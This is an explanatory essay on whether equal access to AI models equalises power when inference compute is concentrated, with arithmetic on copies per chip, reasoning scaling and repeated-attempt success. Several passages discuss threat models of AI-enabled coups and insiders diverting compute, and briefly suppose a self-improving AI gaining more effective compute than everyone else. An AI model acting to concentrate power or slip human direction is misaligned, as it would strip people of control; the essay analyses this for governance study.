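# Why equal access to AI models may not equalize power when inference compute differs

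## The claim that equal model access leaves power unequal

Equal access to AI models is a common answer to the worry that one company or government will monopolise advanced artificial intelligence. If everyone can use the most capable models, nobody should gain an advantage that others cannot match. The objection is that models need computer chips to run, and some companies and states own vastly more chips than anyone else. Two rivals may have the same model, yet one can run a million copies of it and the other ten. The dispute is over whether that difference in hardware becomes a difference in power and, if so, what the law should do about it.

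### Models, copies and kinds of access

A model here is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, though many now also handle images, sound and computer commands. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

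Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Models read and write in tokens, small pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. A model writes an answer by computing one token, adding it to the text so far, and then computing the next. Longer answers therefore take more chip time, as does longer reasoning before an answer. Many companies charge by the token for this reason. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute, the capacity of chips to do such calculations, as the de facto "currency" of access to language models.

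A copy is one running instance of a model working on one task. Duplicating the weights file costs almost nothing, but the duplicate does no work while it sits on a disk, and a running copy takes up chip time for as long as it works. Many copies can share one set of weights and one bank of chips until the chips reach capacity. Serving a popular model to thousands of users takes thousands of chips in specialised data centers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and household computers cannot run the largest models efficiently at that scale.

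People reach models in three ways. Most use an app or website, where the model runs on the developer's chips and the developer decides how much each user gets. Businesses often use a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The model still runs on the developer's chips, and the customer pays for what it uses. In July 2024, TIME described both arrangements as ways for companies to protect their intellectual property, monitor use and bar bad actors. Developers can also publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. This gives users the most freedom, but they have to find the chips themselves.

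People with access to the same model can still differ in how many copies they can run. On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which Reuters reported is smaller than rivals' leading models and runs on a Mac or PC with a single graphics card. Somebody with a good home computer can now have a capable assistant that no company can switch off, but they cannot run a hundred thousand copies of it. Publishing the weights of a much larger model would change what the assistant can do, but the user would need more hardware to run even one copy.

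### Power, wealth and benefit

Power here means the ability to get one's way against the resistance of others, a definition close to that of the sociologist Max Weber. Money often buys power, but the two differ, since a rich litigant can lose in court and a general with modest savings can overthrow a government. Power differs more sharply from benefit. If a free assistant recognises a patient's illness, the patient gains just as much whether or not a drug company runs the same model on 100,000 chips. But in a lawsuit, an election or a war, each side's power depends on its resources relative to the other's. If everyone's use of AI grew tenfold, everyone might live better, but the ratio between the strong and the weak would stay the same.

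In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the effect of openness on people's welfare from its effect on their influence. He expected free software to equalise welfare somewhat, provided that people had the hardware and skill to use it. He was less hopeful about influence. If every developer has the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data become the main remaining sources of unequal performance. Computing power then matters more, and influence over the future should follow existing wealth and political power more closely.

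This is an early form of the hardware objection, though Bostrom was writing mainly about the race to build advanced AI, and the present objection is about running a model that already exists. He did not think it refuted openness. He thought a single company was more likely to make a decisive discovery and keep it secret than to gain a similarly large advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power, because chips were fairly widely spread and a discovery could stay within one company. By that reasoning, open algorithms could leave power unequal, but less unequal than secrecy would. Anyone who raises the hardware objection therefore needs to say whether they are comparing equal access with real equality or with a world where one company keeps the best model to itself.

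### The case for equal access

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the second comparison in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on the day of the Muse Glimmer release. He asks who will have access to superintelligence, AI that goes beyond human capacity, and what they will use it for. He wants to distribute it as widely as possible, with balance of power as "the foundation of safety". He argues that a single superintelligence, however well designed, could not be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some people's values over others'. He would rather have billions of agents, each serving its own user, that compete with and check one another as people and institutions do now. In his view, the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

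He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. He expects that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when litigants' skills and resources often differ. He argues similarly that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had that ability, it would help make every system more secure.

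In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize control of a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat exclusive access to the strongest capabilities as one of the main dangers. They argue that if everyone had those capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. There is also an economic case for wide access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that countries without advanced chips can partly get around that barrier by downloading smaller versions of published models and adapting them to ordinary servers. It also cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

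Falling prices give people with few chips access to performance that was previously the best available. They do less to equalize power between rivals, because the owner of a large data center gets the same discount and can spend the savings on running more copies of the model.

The lawyer example has a similar gap, because it equalises the quality of the lawyers but not the quantity. Both sides of a patent dispute could have access to the same superintelligent lawyer, but one side might run ten thousand copies for a month, reading every document and rehearsing every line of questioning, while the other can afford a single copy for an afternoon. It is far from obvious that they would have equal chances. A blog post on Jeremy Daly's site, which shares the title *The Future is for Everyone* with the essay it criticises, objects to the word "access" because it covers both a free assistant that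 plans weekend recipes and the compute needed to discover drugs or litigate a major case.

Zuckerberg takes differences in compute into account when he discusses how to stop criminals. In an earlier essay, which TIME quoted in 2024, he argued that as long as everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more compute will be able to check bad actors with less. In his 2026 essay, he again argues that defenders will have the compute to generate "significantly more intelligence from the same models". His reply to the fear of a terrorist with a published model therefore relies on the same mechanism that the hardware objection describes. If more compute lets the police prevail over a criminal who has the same model, it should also help a company prevail over its critics, or a government over its opposition. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a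 nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

A defender of Zuckerberg could answer that nobody wants the police and criminals to have equal power, and that an advantage in compute is welcome when the law controls whoever holds it. That seems right, but the safety then comes from legal control over the stronger party, which equal access to models does not provide.

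Meta's essay also relies on more than access when it discusses AI systems that improve themselves. Zuckerberg imagines one that finds ways to get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could have more effective compute than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's chips. To prevent this, he says, people must direct the significant majority of intelligence towards their own goals. He says Meta, the other leading laboratories and the cloud companies must build enough compute to make that possible. He would offer a free allowance and auction capacity beyond it. His condition concerns who gets to use compute and for what, so it could fail even if everyone had access to every model.

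### Where the objection comes from

Critics of "open" AI made this point before the current argument about superintelligence. David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, whom Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* quotes at length, observed that the computing resources needed to build new models, and to use existing ones at scale, are scarce, very expensive and controlled by a few corporations. They made an exception for individual tinkering and for use within private companies, which concedes that published weights do give individuals something. But they deny that this amounts to democratization, because the people who can tinker with a model still can't deploy it across an economy.

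In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) uses their argument against Zuckerberg. She holds that control over compute is as powerful a tool of domination as control over secret weights. She reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's description of chips as fairly widely spread. She argues that Zuckerberg's promise to reserve most compute for people's own goals amounts to "trust us", because it leaves the decision with the companies. She would prefer to regulate the infrastructure in much the same way as telephone networks and utilities.

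Goodman makes two separate objections. The first is that the owners of compute can refuse it to others or set the terms of access, and the second is that they can use it themselves. A cloud company that rents all its chips to paying customers on equal terms largely avoids the second objection but may still be open to the first, because it could change those terms. Her comparison between compute and secret weights also needs more support than she gives it, since a rival can pay to rent chips from another supplier but cannot rent a model that its owner refuses to share.

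The second complaint bears most directly on a state or company with ambitions of its own, and Forethought states it most exactly. The main text of its study recommends that developers share their AI capabilities with several independent parties, from auditors to legislators. According to an appendix, rules against misuse become especially important when a few people might have exclusive use of AI that is superhuman at political strategy or persuasion. The same applies, according to the appendix, where developers share access to the model but "the inference compute necessary to achieve the best capabilities is highly concentrated".

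That is one sentence in a long document, and it gives no estimate of how concentrated compute would have to be, or how much better the best results would be than the ordinary ones. Still, it treats a shared model with concentrated compute as posing the same kind of danger as an unshared model, which makes sense only if capability depends on both the model and the chips it runs on. Elsewhere in the appendix, the authors apply this to AI that does AI research. They say no single team or small group of executives should have significantly stronger capabilities than anyone else, whether through better models or more compute.

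### The argument in four premises

These brief statements combine several claims that require different kinds of evidence. The full argument, for rivals with access to the same model, is as follows.

1. The chips that each rival can use for inference set the number of copies it can run.
2. More copies bring better results.
3. Better results win contests against others who resist.
4. The owners of the most chips can direct them to their own ends.

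If all four premises hold, compute-rich owners, meaning the companies or states that can direct far more inference compute than others with the same model, can get their way against those others despite equal access. But each premise is a matter of degree, and weakness in any of them weakens the conclusion. A thousandfold lead in chips might produce only a modest lead in results, which might hardly affect the outcome of an election.

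Each premise can also fail on its own. The number of chips may not reflect the number of copies if one side runs its model much more efficiently, and Zuckerberg's self-improving system is an extreme example. A party with few chips of its own might rent enough for the one week when it needs them.

Running more copies of a model may stop helping at some point. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord (2025) found that extra inference helps most on tasks with objectively checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and that many techniques reached a plateau beyond which more compute added nothing. He also found that laboratories were raising those plateaus quickly, and he expected that users with more money could buy better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its model that used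 the most inference compute.

Better results may not be enough to win. Courts have procedures and crowded dockets, as the post on Jeremy Daly's site notes, and a judge will not read ten thousand briefs just because one party can write them. These limits do not guarantee that the poorer side does well, since outcomes still depend on evidence and money, according to the same post. In other contests, a defender may need only a certain amount of AI work to be safe, and once the defender has done that much, the attacker gains nothing from doing more.

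Chip owners may also not be free to use their chips as they wish. A cloud company has contracts with its customers and needs their money, while a government must answer to courts and a legislature. How much these limits restrain owners will vary. Forethought suspects that senior figures at an AI company could direct extra compute to their own projects. If so, the contest for power might begin inside the company, among people who all nominally use the same model.

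The right policy depends on which premise fails, if any. If extra copies soon stop helping, then mandated access, a legal or contractual duty on developers to let others use their most capable models, might be nearly enough. If the premise that fails is that owners can use their chips freely, contracts and oversight deserve the attention. If all four premises hold well enough, a duty to share models would leave the main source of unequal power in place. Existing rules would not solve this problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute governance as governments now practise it "a governance of training", because its thresholds apply to the computation used to make a model and do not limit how many copies anyone may run afterwards. The policy question is therefore whether mandated access can keep the holders of advanced AI in check by itself, or whether it also needs limits on the inference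 compute that any one party may direct, or outside control over the data centers that supply it.

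## How many copies of a model a stock of chips can run

The first premise, that a rival's chips set the number of copies it can run, comes down to division. A running copy needs a certain number of operations each second, meaning multiplications and additions, and a chip can do only so many. The number of copies is what the chips can do divided by what one copy needs:

copies = (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

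Peak operations per second is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that does nothing but arithmetic. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of the peak they reach. "Parameters" is another word for weights, and the active ones are those the model uses on any one token. In many large models, these are a small part of the total. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with published weights, has about a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which accounts for the 2. The last factor is how fast each copy works.

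Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 200 billion operations. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ operations a second. A chip that peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 30% utilisation does 3 × 10¹⁴, enough for 30 copies. A holder of 100 chips can then run 3,000 copies, and a holder of a million can run 30 million.

These round numbers are close to published estimates. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. It assumes a utilisation of 5% to 30%, so the example's figure is at the generous end. It also estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, and used roughly 44% of that capacity for inference. The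 example's stock of a million chips is therefore realistic.

### Why real chips run fewer copies

The formula counts only arithmetic, but a chip also has to move data. To write a token, it must read the model's weights from memory, at a speed called its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long this takes for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes a little under a thousandth of a second. If the rack serves only a few copies, each pass produces only a few tokens, and the arithmetic units sit idle while the rack reads the weights.

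Operators get around this by batching, or running many copies in step so that each reading of the weights serves them all. Without any allowance for practical losses, Epoch AI's equations give a rack a total output of about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 copies and about 667,000 with 870. Beyond 870 copies, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding more slows the others without raising total output.

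Batching helps less when copies have long contexts, where a context is all the text a copy is working with. The chip stores intermediate results for that text to avoid reprocessing it for each new token. Each copy has its own store, which the chip must read for every token that copy writes. For Kimi K2.6, each store takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens of context, which scales proportionally to about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. The model must also process its input before it can write anything, and the simple formula omits that work.

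Epoch AI compared its equations with 111 test runs on real hardware and concluded that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. It then estimated how many tokens a second the 3.4 million GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate. Dividing its totals by the number of chips, and then by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed it considers acceptable, gives the number of copies each chip can run.

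| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Total output, tokens per second | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 4 |

For the same model on a GB200, with a peak of 10¹⁶ operations a second and 65% utilisation, the simple formula gives about 2,900 copies per chip. Most of the gap between this figure and the table's comes from the input the model has to read. In the first row, the model processes nine tokens for each one it writes, which alone reduces 2,900 to about 320. At the longest contexts the simple formula is wrong by a factor of several hundred, so it is safer for comparing two chip holders than for predicting how many copies either can run.

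Long contexts are now normal. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that most production traffic comes from agents, models that work through a task over many steps and carry a long record of it. But the table may understate how many copies can do such work. Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas in the coding tasks that *AgentX* used to test chips, over 95% of the stored context was reusable from one step to the next. Memory can also be the limit. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes chips serving agents that have spare arithmetic capacity and bandwidth but no room in memory for another copy's context.

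Most of these corrections shrink everyone's count by the same factor. With the longest contexts in the table, the holder of 100 chips can run about 400 copies and the holder of a million can run 4 million, which is still ten thousand times as many. But very small holders get less out of each chip. One GB200 has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K2.6 takes at least three, and somebody with only ten tasks to run cannot fill a batch. Small holders would usually do better to buy tokens from a company that batches their requests with other people's, but then the company sets the terms.

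### Trading copies for speed

The number of copies a stock of chips can run depends on how fast each copy runs. According to the formula, a chip that can run 30 copies at 50 tokens a second can also run 15 at 100 or 300 at 5. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, describes a leading company that uses only 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. By the same arithmetic, the same compute could run 50 million copies at human speed.

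On real hardware, making each copy faster reduces total output, because fast copies need small batches. In Epoch AI's equations, cutting the batch on a rack from 870 copies to 100 makes each copy about 40% faster but reduces the rack's total output by more than 80%. Someone with a few chips can seldom give up that much output. Someone with many chips can, and will want to when a job's steps must be done in order, because extra copies can't start later steps until the earlier ones are finished.

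### Published estimates

The best-known figure comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that *Counting AGIs* quotes. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run "millions of instances of it", assuming the cluster sizes projected for about 2027 and copies that worked at 10 to 100 times human speed. An older estimate in *Counting AGIs* was that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing ten words a second. Both estimates start from the chips that trained the model, so they describe what its developer could do on the day training ends, and don't apply to a rival who receives the weights without those chips.

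Denain and colleagues estimated how many human workers GPT-5's output was equivalent to, instead of how many copies were running. From OpenAI's chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sends, they estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. They converted tokens into days of human work in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, they settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They stressed that this applied only to tasks that AI could already do.

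A cruder method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips amount to only about 100,000 workers.

Forethought's much larger figure also depends on a comparison with the brain. Davidson and his co-authors write that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run "millions or billions of copies" if each copy is as efficient as a brain. In their example, a single AI project runs between 1 and 10 billion copies, equal to 5 to 50 billion human workers because AI does not sleep or take weekends off. Billions of copies look hard to reach if a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. A billion such copies would need about ten thousand times the compute that Denain and colleagues attributed to OpenAI's inference in 2025, while Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 450-fold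 in five years. If OpenAI's inference compute grew at that rate, it could run tens of millions of copies. To run billions, one project would need a much bigger share of the world's chips, or the brain would have to use far fewer operations than assumed here.

A more recent estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from shipments of high-bandwidth memory instead of from the brain. This memory is the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye calculated how many chips the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 would allow, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as about 30 to 170 million agents running the most capable models at once. If they ran day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The same chips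 could run 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

That is a total for the whole world, and some of the hardware may come into use late because data centers take time to build. But the figure is based on tests of how many agents real chips can serve, so it is more reliable than any comparison with the brain. The number of copies also depends heavily on the model. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million copies for Claude Fable 5, so a holder who can make do with DeepSeek's model gets at least thirty times as many. A party with few chips can make up part of its shortfall in copies this way, but it then gives up the equality of models that the access rules were supposed to provide.

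### Longer reasoning leaves fewer copies

Longer reasoning uses chips that could be running other copies. Ord points out that if a laboratory reaches a new level of ability by using a hundred times more inference on each task, then on the day of release its chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once as they could if it had reached that level through more training. Amodei's millions of copies would become tens of thousands. Ord notes that one could also describe this as the same number of copies working a hundred times more slowly, since the work done per day falls equally either way.

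He thinks this would soften the impact of the first AI systems to match human workers. For a while, they might even cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread through the economy.

Longer reasoning can widen the practical gap between rivals with unequal hardware. In the earlier example, a hundredfold rise in reasoning takes the holder of a million chips from 30 million copies to 300,000, and the holder of 100 chips from 3,000 to 30. Both lose 99% of their copies, but the first can still work on thousands of problems at once, while the second has to choose a few. Someone with a single chip drops from 30 copies to less than one, and must wait over three times as long for each answer even if the chip does nothing else. Whether the party with fewer chips needs the longer reasoning depends on how much it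 improves the answers.

### Why cheaper inference does not close the gap

Inference keeps getting cheaper, and one might reply that people with few chips will therefore soon be able to run as many copies as they want. Emberson and Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, is a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on it in January 2025 at a cost of about 30 cents a question, and by the middle of 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence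 is Falling Rapidly*).

Other measures show a much slower decline in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Month-to-month changes in the price of the same model amounted to a decline of only about 10% a year. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half each year, still far less than 13-fold. Consistent with Ord's point, the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

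Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest model that can pass a fixed test, so their figure suits a buyer who needs a certain standard of work and will switch models to get it. Zhu's index tracks prices across the market, and its result depends heavily on which tests he uses to judge quality. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, against a total decline of 0.73. For someone with a legal right to one particular model, the 10% figure may be the most relevant, and it is small.

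Even the fastest of these declines would not narrow the gap between rivals, because the owner of a large data center gets the same discount. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz summarise a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown, which divides the gains from more efficient computing into two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys better performance, so those who spend the most move ahead again. The paper models training, where the big spenders stay ahead because they discover each new capability first.

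The same reasoning applies to running a model that everyone already has. If the cost of a copy falls 13-fold, a budget that paid for 3,000 copies pays for 39,000, and one that paid for 30 million pays for 390 million. The richer party still has ten thousand times as many. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the poorer party would reach 30 million copies in about three and a half years, or in twelve or thirteen years at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate. By then its rival could afford 300 billion. Heim and Pilz say in a footnote that large investors could use their bigger budgets to run more copies of a model or to run them faster, though they are discussing defences against misuse, not a struggle between rivals.

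The access effect still benefits anyone who needs only a fixed amount of work done, such as a clinic with scans to read. Heim and Pilz make a similar point about tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and others could catch up.

The ratio stays fixed only if everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency and nobody changes how much they spend. Heim and Pilz state both assumptions, but neither is safe. They observe that large investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods to themselves, both of which widen the gap. Newer chips can also widen it. Operations per second are a poor measure of a chip's inference performance, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for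 memory and communication between chips. Using that measure, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Someone who buys the latest hardware therefore gains more copies than the operation count suggests, and someone stuck with old chips falls further behind.

Prices may not fall for the largest models either. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. It therefore expected the largest models to become more expensive to use and most people to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain, and it thought smaller models would improve quickly enough that ordinary users would not lose any ability.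 But those users would still be running a weaker model than people who could pay for the best one, even if everyone had the same legal right to use it.

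## What more copies and longer reasoning add to results

The second premise is that more copies bring better results. If two software companies have the same model but one has a hundred times as many chips, that company can let a copy reason about a hard bug for a hundred times as long, or have a hundred copies attempt it separately. It can also give the bug to a single copy, as its rival does, and put the other ninety-nine to work on other bugs. The returns to inference compute, meaning how much results improve as more is used, differ greatly between these uses.

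Running copies of a model on many tasks at once brings the most predictable return. If the model fixes 60% of bugs, ten copies working on ten bugs will fix about six, and a thousand copies on a thousand bugs will fix about 600. Results grow almost in proportion to the number of copies until useful tasks run out, which can happen early. A hospital has only so many scans to read, and a company that fixes its worst bugs first gains less from the thousandth repair than from the first. Other work, such as screening possible drugs, has no obvious end, so a hundredfold lead in chips can mean a hundredfold lead in work done.

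Extra compute on a single task can't pay off in that way, because nobody gains much from solving the same problem twice.

### Many attempts at one task

Suppose a copy has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and so a probability 1 − p of failing. If k copies try independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

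| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If a model solves a problem half the time, ten attempts will almost certainly solve it, so the owner of a large data center gains almost nothing by making ten thousand. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone who can run 100 attempts will probably fail, while someone who can run 10,000 will almost certainly succeed. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the person running 10,000 is about a hundred times as likely to succeed, but both will probably fail.

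Extra chips therefore matter most for problems that are too hard for the poorer party's budget but within reach of the richer party's. As models improve, these problems move up the table and out of this range, and harder ones replace them. Sharing a better model with everyone can therefore remove the richer party's advantage on current problems while giving it the same advantage on harder ones.

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so someone has to be able to pick out the right one. Mathematicians can use Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and programmers can run tests. Lawyers have no comparable way to check thousands of draft briefs. Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. If one attempt in a thousand is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every right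 one. Making more attempts does not improve that ratio. Large numbers of attempts become useful only when the checker's error rate is well below the model's success rate.

Without a way to check answers, a user can run the model many times and take the most common answer. This works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

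The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Say a model solves half of a set of problems 20% of the time and the other half never. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve only half of them, but the formula, using the average success rate of 10%, predicts nearly all. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when problems differ in difficulty in this way, repeated attempts always succeed less often than the average rate would suggest.

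It also shows that the share of problems left unsolved can fall very slowly, in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of attempts and α depends on how many of the problems are very hard. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. If α is 0.25, that is 16 times as many, and a party with ten thousand times its rival's chips still leaves a tenth as many problems unsolved as its rival does. The model also can't solve some problems, however many attempts it makes.

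More varied attempts can help. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a method that discourages a model from repeating itself across attempts. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model used this method to solve 54% of the 61 problems it had never solved with ordinary sampling. On MATH, a harder set, the gain for such problems was only 17%. On GSM8K problems that the model already solved more than 35% of the time, the gain was zero to three decimal places. The method therefore helped where the formula leaves room for improvement, but much less when the problems were harder and the model found fewer new answers.

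A better model may also make extra attempts more productive. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) measured success over repeated attempts on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, for models trained with different amounts of compute. Success followed a power law that was steeper for models trained with more compute, so each doubling of attempts removed a larger share of their remaining failures. If that holds more widely, legislation that gives everyone a better model also makes every chip more useful, including those of whoever owns the most.

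Small tests are a poor guide to what a model can do with a very large compute budget. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of its first hundred, and if it does, the test can't distinguish it from a model that can never succeed. With 10,000 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that adding more tasks to a test doesn't remove this limitation. Forecasts of success at larger budgets depend on an assumption about how difficult the unsolved problems are. Somebody who can run only a hundred attempts may therefore not know what a rival with more compute can do with the same model.

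### Longer reasoning

A copy can also keep working on the same attempt, checking its steps and trying other approaches. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern that had already appeared in experiments, in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. If ten times the reasoning adds ten percentage points, a hundred times adds twenty. A large lead in compute then brings a modest lead in accuracy, though a few points may decide whether a system is good enough to use.

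Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing longer reasoning with more training. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and uses pre-training, the main stage of training, as the yardstick:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

He bases the rule on earlier research in which ten times the inference often improved performance as much as three to ten times the pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations gets 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference. The rule adds 0.7 to the training exponent for each tenfold increase in inference, which gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ operations.

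The same arithmetic applies to rivals who share a model. If one has 10,000 times as many chips as the other and both use all their chips on a single problem, the one with more chips works as if its model had about 630 times as much pre-training. Ellis-Mohr and his co-authors put the growth of training compute for leading models at four to five times a year, so this equals a lead of four or five years. The advantage is large, but the rival with more chips gets it on only one problem at a time and has to give up all the other work those chips could do.

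Ord found that many techniques plateau, which limits how often anyone could get this much out of longer reasoning. A model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might gain nothing from most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. But plateaus move, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. While a plateau lasts, it helps the poorer party, which can match its rival by buying enough compute to reach the plateau. New techniques that raise the plateau reopen the gap, even if their inventors publish them.

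The gains also depend on the task. Ord expects the largest gains on problems that people solve by slow, methodical thought and on those that take people a long time. An owner of many chips can reserve the extra compute for such problems, using perhaps a thousand times the normal amount on a deep question in mathematics and no more than usual on an easy email.

Longer reasoning can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that a new technique for combining attempts let Qwen3-4B, a small model with published weights, perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini on its high reasoning setting. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Somebody with plenty of chips and a slightly worse model may therefore do better than somebody with the best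 model and very few chips, and giving both of them the best model would still leave the difference in chips.

Long tasks raise a separate difficulty, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), citing Ord's work, describes sharply diminishing returns to extra inference on this measure so far. In the paper's simple account of what limits the time horizon, a model that makes a fatal mistake on each step with probability ε has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps with a 1% error rate and about 690 with a 0.1% error rate.

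Extra tokens lengthen the tasks a model can do only if they reduce the error at each step. When each step has a reliable check, this can take very little extra compute. If a model with a 1% error rate gets a second, independent try whenever a step fails, its effective error rate drops to 0.01%. It can then manage about 6,900 steps for only 1% more compute, which almost anyone could obtain. Without a check, even a large amount of compute may not find the mistake. In both cases, having more chips matters less than the length of the task might suggest.

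### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task between them and share what they find. This costs tokens, because each agent has to read its instructions and the messages of the others. *PACE* (2026) calculates how many tokens are left for reasoning each time an agent takes a turn:

tokens per turn = (total budget − overhead of all agents) ÷ (agents × rounds)

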